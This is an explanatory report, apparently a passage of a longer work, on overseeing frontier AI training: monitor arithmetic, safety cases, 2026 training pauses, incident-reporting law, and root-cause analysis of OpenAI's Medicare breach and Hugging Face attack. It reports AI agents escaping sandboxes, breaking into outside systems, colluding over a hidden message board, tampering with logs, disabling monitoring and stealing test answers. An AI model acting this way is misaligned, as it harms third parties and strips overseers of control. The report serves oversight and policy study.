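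A second stage can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that staff must read. If an automated investigator examined every flag, dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, staff would receive about 18 flags a day, 8 of them real, which a small team could read properly. However, the two stages together would miss two of the ten bad records, and the investigator would use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as generating the monitored output, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that the amount varies.

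The second stage is even more important for noticing a trend. If the number of bad records rose from 10 to 50 a day, the first monitor's flags would go from about 1,009 to 1,045. A total of that size commonly varies by about 30 from day to day by chance, so nobody would notice the fivefold increase. After the second stage, the count would rise from 18 to about 50, which is hard to miss. An alert for rising misconduct should therefore count confirmed cases.

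To do this calculation for a real run, an overseer would need the developer to disclose its error rates. OpenAI has not released figures on how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A very low number of stops could mean the models behave well or the monitors miss things. To tell which, the overseer could ask the developer to insert invented bad records into the stream and count how many the monitors find.

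### Making the developer argue for the run

With threshold alerts, a run continues until a measurement crosses a threshold. A safety case instead requires the developer to justify continuing, as the Pentagon must justify continuing a program after a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied them to AI and argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

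OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run, with full safety cases as a long-term aim. OpenAI doubted that safety cases could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not design. The paper's guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment.

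In a safety case for RL, developers must explain how several safeguards work together. OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence on alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should find and repair faulty training tasks and track whether the model recognises tests, with set thresholds at which the run may not continue. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to leave out its real plans.

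In the invented run, the model makes 10 bad attempts a day. Suppose the sandbox, the model's sealed computer environment, stops 99 in 100 of them, so one gets out every ten days on average. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of these escapes in time, it misses one every 100 days on average. Over a 50-day RL stage, the chance of at least one undetected escape is about 40 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do outside the sandbox, so the case also needs the capability scores.

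This arithmetic is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. A model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. The figures also go out of date as the model learns. If a later checkpoint finds a way to escape the sandbox half the time, there will be an undetected escape every two days. OpenAI sensibly recommends attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from the run itself. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company did this kind of testing on its own systems, its models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

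According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require someone other than the safety case's main authors to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. Auditors need enough access to check the claims, and the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately if, for instance, a new security flaw invalidates the case.

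OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over a series of steps, now needs an approved safety case before Control Room will let it run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal deployment and from there to release.

In practice, a safety case differs most clearly from a threshold when evidence is missing. If a monitor loses a week of records, a threshold system reports no breach and the run continues. Under a safety case, the team has lost part of its argument and must replace that part or stop the run. A safety case can also cover a danger that nobody can measure well with numbers. The team still needs alerts so that somebody notices when one of the safety case's assumptions has become false.

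Safety cases share the weakness of the Pentagon's certifications, because the developer's own people write and judge them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks OpenAI's list would greatly improve on current practice if the company carried it out in full. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he doubts that completing the list would show that training a sufficiently advanced AI was safe. He worries that a case built by listing risks can leave out the one that matters. He would also give a veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff, and count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. In the invented run, counting attempts would put 10 problems a day on record, compared with one in ten days if only successful escapes counted.

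### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew this commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk as its models improve. The company's reasoning concerned what happens when one developer pauses to add safety measures and its rivals do not. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

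The argument has some merit. If the most careful company stops while others continue, it may lose its influence over how the industry develops. But the policy is then weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners, so an overseer cannot rely on it to stop a run.

Even so, both companies held back work later in the year:

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What restarted it |
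|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Misconduct that its tests had missed | Until new safeguards were ready | New tests and whole-session monitoring, with limited access at first |
| OpenAI: RL on models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, after smaller runs |
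| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days, until 1 October | Training without internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release cancelled | Further RL planned on the same base model |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

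The companies made all these decisions themselves. OpenAI does not name the person or committee that ordered the August pause in either of its two accounts, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the company followed its own procedure or its leaders decided that things had gone too far. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the US government of the delay to Astra.

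A capability threshold fixed in advance clearly contributed only to the August pauses, and an attack that had already happened contributed to those too. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework. Its July pause followed misconduct that staff saw in ordinary use. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission before continuing a task. On 1 September, less than a month before it abandoned the new version, OpenAI had called that predecessor its most aligned model to date. Good evidence about one model evidently does not carry over to the next, even when the two are closely related.

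The September pause is the best test of alerts on behaviour. On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI says that its monitor caught this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The alert worked, but the containment had failed only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run on the basis of new security requirements. In a written safety case for that restart, OpenAI would have had to defend the internet restrictions, and a determined critic might have asked about DNS, though nobody can know whether one would have.

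Anthropic's delay most closely follows the logic of a safety case. The company decided that its alignment work and security were not good enough for the next generation of models, and it postponed training until they were. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Because the delay did not depend on a breach, it came before the run, when stopping loses the least work and there is no half-trained model to contain.

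The delay was also entirely Anthropic's choice, and Amodei presents such measures as experiments that the company may change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wants laws to slow frontier development. Mowshowitz had argued in September that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back its next large models. If he was right about the lead, the delay is consistent with the February policy and gives little indication of what Anthropic would do if it were in second place.

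OpenAI also reported that pausing brought great expense and long delays to research. Experts told Fortune, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the computing for its investigation of the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has since complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Expense and delay create pressure to restart from the first day of a pause, so the developer should write down the conditions for restarting before it stops, or at least before it knows how long the repairs will take. Some conditions are much easier to check than others. An outside inspector could test whether the models were off the internet, a step OpenAI took in October, but only OpenAI could say when it had enough of the "more evidence of alignment" it wanted in August before its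 largest run went ahead.

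## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Most alerts in a training program go to the developer's own staff. Governments normally find out later, if the company tells them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies to report some events, but the laws differ considerably in what they count as an incident and how long a company has to report it.

### What California requires

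California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known by its bill number, SB 53. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
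- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

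Only the fourth kind of incident is reportable to the state before anyone is hurt, and it must still be linked to catastrophe. If a model escaped its sandbox and read a stranger's files, the company probably would not have to report it.

SB 53 covers models that the company uses only internally, and the incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. It is less clear whether the law covers models still in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 90-day run on 50,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold on about day 58. Read literally, the law would not cover an incident on day 40, although the company would already be a frontier developer.

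A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The ordinary report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to give a cause, and amending the report when it learns more is optional.

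The public sees very little of the incident reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the emergency office must give the legislature and governor an annual summary that combines information from the reports and keeps it anonymous. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying them.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million that fail to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to.

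Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Only officials who need the information may read these confidential summaries. This duty is the part of SB 53 closest to continuous review, because it applies even when no incident has occurred. However, the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law gives the office no explicit right to inspect the records behind them.

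### Other deadlines

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law in many respects but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. Serious incidents include a single death, serious harm to a person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable models must report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and where appropriate to national authorities.

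The voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines. A developer that signs the code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The code covers the model's whole life cycle, so developers must also report incidents that happen before release. Signatories also commit to sending updates while the problem continues and a final report once they have resolved it. Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

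### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

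OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Even so, the government took a long time to find out:

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
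| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The email came 83 days after the breach, counting both dates on the same calendar. The count is 84 if it runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, because the breach happened between about four and five in the morning in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and may have known earlier, so detection could have taken less than 54 days and reporting more than 29.

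A reporting deadline affects only those 29 days. The next table applies each deadline to the case as if the clock had started on 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 days |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 69 days |
| 5 days, as in the European code for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 59 days |
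| 72 hours, as in New York | 15 August | 57 days |
| Immediately | 12 August | 54 days |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would have saved 12 days, which could matter a great deal if an attacker were still inside a hospital's network. But even an immediate report would have left nearly two-thirds of the delay.

It's also doubtful that California's deadline would have applied. Nobody was hurt and, according to the published facts, the agent got past the portal's defences but did not deceive OpenAI's monitors. Under the European code, a company could argue that the breach was not serious enough to report. Even if a company had reported such a breach to Californian or European authorities, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, might not have learned of it. SB 53 lets California officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government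 and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments or the owner of the damaged system. An overseer should require the developer to tell the owner as well, since only the owner can repair the server.

The owner also has to be ready to receive the message. OpenAI sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public. The agency's security team didn't see it until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The national cyber coordinator, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Emailing a general inbox technically counts as giving notice, but if a rule had also required OpenAI to telephone a named official, the time saved would have been greater than some of the differences between the legal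 deadlines.

Detection caused the longest delay. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while looking back through what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, it might have found the breach much later or never. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to notice the breach.

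A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, and perhaps a small reason not to. An overseer could require developers to run their latest monitors over stored transcripts at fixed intervals. With a search every 30 days, a breach that the monitor could recognise would go undetected for 15 days on average and 30 at most, plus the time the search takes. Incident reports should also give both the date of the event and the date of discovery. California requires only the date of the event, so its officials cannot calculate from the required entries how long a company took to discover the incident.

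### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

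California makes two legal claims against OpenAI. Under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs its value to society.

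The title page cites these two older laws and not SB 53, although a claim of unlawful business practice can rest on a breach of another statute. The older laws suit the state's purpose better in some respects. Neither requires 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. They also let a court order changes to how a company works, whereas SB 53 provides only a financial penalty for failing to report an incident.

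California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its testing, return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, but the order to change its testing would probably cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

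According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the state of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents it was testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are events the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face, and the total counts them all equally.

The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the events. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) relays a passage from the complaint, first reported by CyberScoop, in which the state dismisses OpenAI's replies to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state learned the number of incidents but little about what happened in most of them.

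According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found. He called the company's response to the attack extensive and transparent. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cited the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office.

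No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance. A watchdog group had already accused the company in February of violating SB 53, a California law on AI safety, by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

### Near misses

The hypothetical RL run from the discussion of safety cases would produce 500 bad attempts and about five sandbox escapes over 50 days. If no escape hurts anyone and none involves deception that points to a catastrophe, the company would not have to send California any incident reports during the run. An overseer relying on legally required reports could not tell this run from one in which the model never misbehaved.

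A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because a safeguard worked or because of luck. Near misses are valuable because they are common enough to show a trend before a disaster. If sandbox escapes rise from five in one training run to 20 in the next, the sandbox is probably getting weaker relative to the models, even if none of the 25 escapes did any damage.

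A practical rule for AI training would cover any event in which a model gets past a security boundary, enters a system it has no permission to use, or interferes with its own monitoring. The amount of harm would determine how quickly the company must report the event. For example, the company might report an entry into someone else's system within 72 hours, describe each contained escape in a monthly report, and give only a total for attempts that the sandbox stopped. It would then describe each of the five escapes and report the other 495 attempts as one number. Without these tiers, a small staff would receive ten reports a day from a single run.

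Interference with monitoring deserves the strictest treatment because it can hide other incidents. According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is much closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the Medicare breach was. OpenAI's duty to report it would still depend on whether the agents used deception and whether the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company would be the first to judge both.

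OpenAI has voluntarily moved towards wider disclosure. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a framework from 16 September under which the company says it will lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". For early warning, this is a better test than California's, because nobody knows on the first day how significant an unfamiliar event is. But OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed earlier incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. A company can also withdraw a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient.

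Incident totals can be misleading, since a company with excellent monitors may report 80 incidents while a careless competitor reports three. To compare the totals, an overseer would need to know each company's monitoring error rates and how much activity it searched.

### Making it safer to report

OpenAI's count of its own failures is now central to a lawsuit against it. In response, some lawyers at other companies will advise their clients to investigate less, write less down or define "loss of control" more narrowly. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but it doesn't stop the state from using them as evidence against the company that filed them.

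Individual employees have reason to worry too. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama has demanded the names of those who raised a safety concern at the company. The state may want witnesses who can show what managers knew. But an engineer may avoid asking about a strange transcript in writing if they expect the question to lead to a subpoena.

American aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, their regulator, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

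An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would need changes. Aviation has many pilots, but only a handful of companies could file a report about a frontier model, so experts could often guess which one did even with identifying details removed. The reporter would also usually be a company with billions of dollars at stake. If reporting gave it immunity, it might report every failure without fixing any.

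It seems sensible for a regulator to agree not to use a prompt near-miss report as evidence for a penalty, while remaining free to act on facts it found elsewhere, on actual harm, or on a failure to fix a known fault. Penalties for concealing an incident should be larger than those for the incident itself, so that a company that finds a breach is always better off reporting it. A body separate from the regulator could receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives them and the Attorney General brings the lawsuits, but either may pass the reports on to other agencies.

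Some incidents will surface only if an employee reports them. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, but must not show a report to an officer or director it accuses.

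If an employee shows in court that the disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and, if the employee wins, make the developer pay their legal fees.

However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training tasks and notices an escape might not qualify. Outside evaluators are not employees, so the definition appears to exclude them as well. California's general whistleblower law protects other workers who report violations, but many near misses violate no law.

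In the Medicare case, a member of OpenAI's security team could not have counted on SB 53 for protection if they had warned the Australian government on 12 August, as soon as the team had a record of the breach. The danger was not catastrophic, the company had arguably not violated SB 53, and foreign governments are not among the recipients the law lists. A better rule would protect anyone working at a developer, including contractors and evaluators, who reports a security breach or near miss to a regulator or to the owner of the affected system.

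## Finding the root causes of an incident

In the incident reports they send to the authorities, companies seldom explain why something went wrong. Finding the reason takes a root-cause analysis, like those RAND carried out on weapons programs. After an AI incident, investigators have to preserve the records, build a timeline, sort the suspected causes and test each one. Then somebody has to make corrections and check that they work.

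The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates these steps well, because both OpenAI and outsiders published long accounts of it. OpenAI was testing two of its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately in sealed environments, but they exchanged messages through a shared server that supplied them with software, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

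### Who investigated, and with what access

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside experts it had engaged to assist its lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for the analysis. They couldn't run the internal research model that did most of the damage, or search OpenAI's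 systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were running the internal model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A few refused to join, but most joined because they thought it would help the group.

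OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate and how OpenAI had responded. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The independent report is therefore strong evidence about the agents' conduct, but the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account for causes in training and management.

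### Preserving the records

Stopping an attack can destroy evidence of it. According to its technical report, OpenAI took the shared server offline on 5 July, after agents had taken control of it, and saved its storage before building a replacement. That was the right order because the rebuild wiped the message board. After the attack, OpenAI moved the saved copies of the internal model into restricted storage. This protects the most important piece of evidence, but OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could not run the model. A full inquiry would eventually have to run the model somewhere secure to see whether it behaves the same way again.

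Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none recorded the time of individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct approximate times. They estimated how much activity was missing with a check that any overseer could copy. They chose 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

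The agents had also tampered with the records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, making the record of a command or its result differ from what really happened. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. An inquiry should settle this early, because the rest of its work depends on the records.

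Some transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to read them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had little choice with that much material and only six days, but having another company's model read the transcripts as well would have been a useful precaution.

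### Building the timeline

OpenAI's table of technical events makes it possible to compare the warnings with the start of the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from start of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking others for a missing file | 60 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared server; around this time an internal team notices | 46 before |
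| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server | 15 before |
| 27 June | A security alert; staff on call advise that the run need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find the break-in and take the server offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board | 3 before |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face's systems begins | 0 |
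| 19 July | Another alert; OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 8 after |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. Based on the table, failing to act seems to have done more harm. On 27 June, responders had already connected the alert to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

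All three security alarms came from unusual traffic or a failing server, and none from the agents' written reasoning, although the agents discussed their plans openly there.

The repair of 5 and 6 July blocked several known routes and dealt with the way the agents had taken control of the server. The investigators' first transcripts begin at about 21:00 GMT on 7 July, and an agent was back on the internet by 00:06.

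### Testing each cause

A trigger sets off a particular failure. Contributing conditions make the failure more likely or more serious. A root cause is a condition that will keep producing similar failures if nobody changes it. To test a suspected cause, investigators ask whether the failure would have happened without it.

| Suspected cause | Role | Would the attack have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|
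| The flaw that let agents back onto the internet | Trigger | Probably, by another route |
| Tasks that no model could solve | Contributing condition | Probably not on the same scale |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests | Contributing condition | Perhaps, if staff had ignored the alert |
| Training that rewarded cheating and probing | Root cause | Probably not, but the evidence is indirect |
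| Warnings that did not reach people able to stop the tests | Root cause | Probably not |

The specific flaw is the easiest cause to name but the least useful, because agents had used other routes in May and June, and another message board had appeared about five hours before the main one. When either of two faults could produce the same result, testing the removal of one at a time will wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Investigators should therefore test the general condition behind the faults. In this incident, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other shared a server that could reach the internet. Without such a server, they could hardly have organised an attack by 700 agents.

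The evidence that the unsolvable tasks were a cause is stronger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to reach the board the longer they reasoned, and agents work longer on hard tasks, so the extra time may be the cause instead. To separate the two causes, an investigator could repeat the tests once without the unsolved tasks and once with them but with much less time.

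Changing one condition at a time can overturn an alarming explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Singh in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke that instruction after the tool stopped working. This looked like possible deception, but the behaviour disappeared when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed, which suggests the model had been confused. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the ExploitGym instructions clearly forbade other approaches and the agents discussed that rule at length.

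OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports one such test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. It had left these out of the July tests, along with other safeguards, partly to measure the models' full ability. The result makes it plausible that the missing safeguards contributed to the incident, though OpenAI ran the experiment afterwards and has not claimed that it recreated the attack.

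OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it had improved the monitors used in its investigation using what it had learned about this behaviour, so detection may have been easier for them than for any monitor in July. On-call staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

Training is probably the deepest technical cause. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the test kept the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that produced the internal model and found that such probing became more common as training went on. Agents communicated without permission at a fairly constant rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

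This shows that the behaviour grew during training, but not which part of the training was responsible. METR had proposed a more direct test in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would remove the suspect training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour still appeared. This could be very expensive for a frontier model, but a cheaper version would restart from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour became common and train briefly with and without the faulty tasks.

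### Where the accounts disagree

Fortune (2026) and others initially attributed the attack to the agents wanting the answers to their test. OpenAI still describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already obtained the answers illegitimately, but they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

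The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the agents had wanted answers, storing the answers more securely would have removed their reason to attack, but it would do little about agents that already have the answers and want to deceive a grader. The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better, and OpenAI's own summary supports much of it.

Several of the factors behind the incident were not rare. Agents had been misusing the server since the spring, and the rates of probing and serious unauthorised communication had been rising in training. OpenAI calls the incident the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is fair as a description of the whole combination.

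OpenAI also changed how it described the main model. In July it called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and in August it called it a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Both descriptions could be accurate if its plans changed. An investigator would want the project records to see what OpenAI planned, because a company may apply weaker safeguards to a model it never expects to sell. The independent report could not settle the question because OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used the model.

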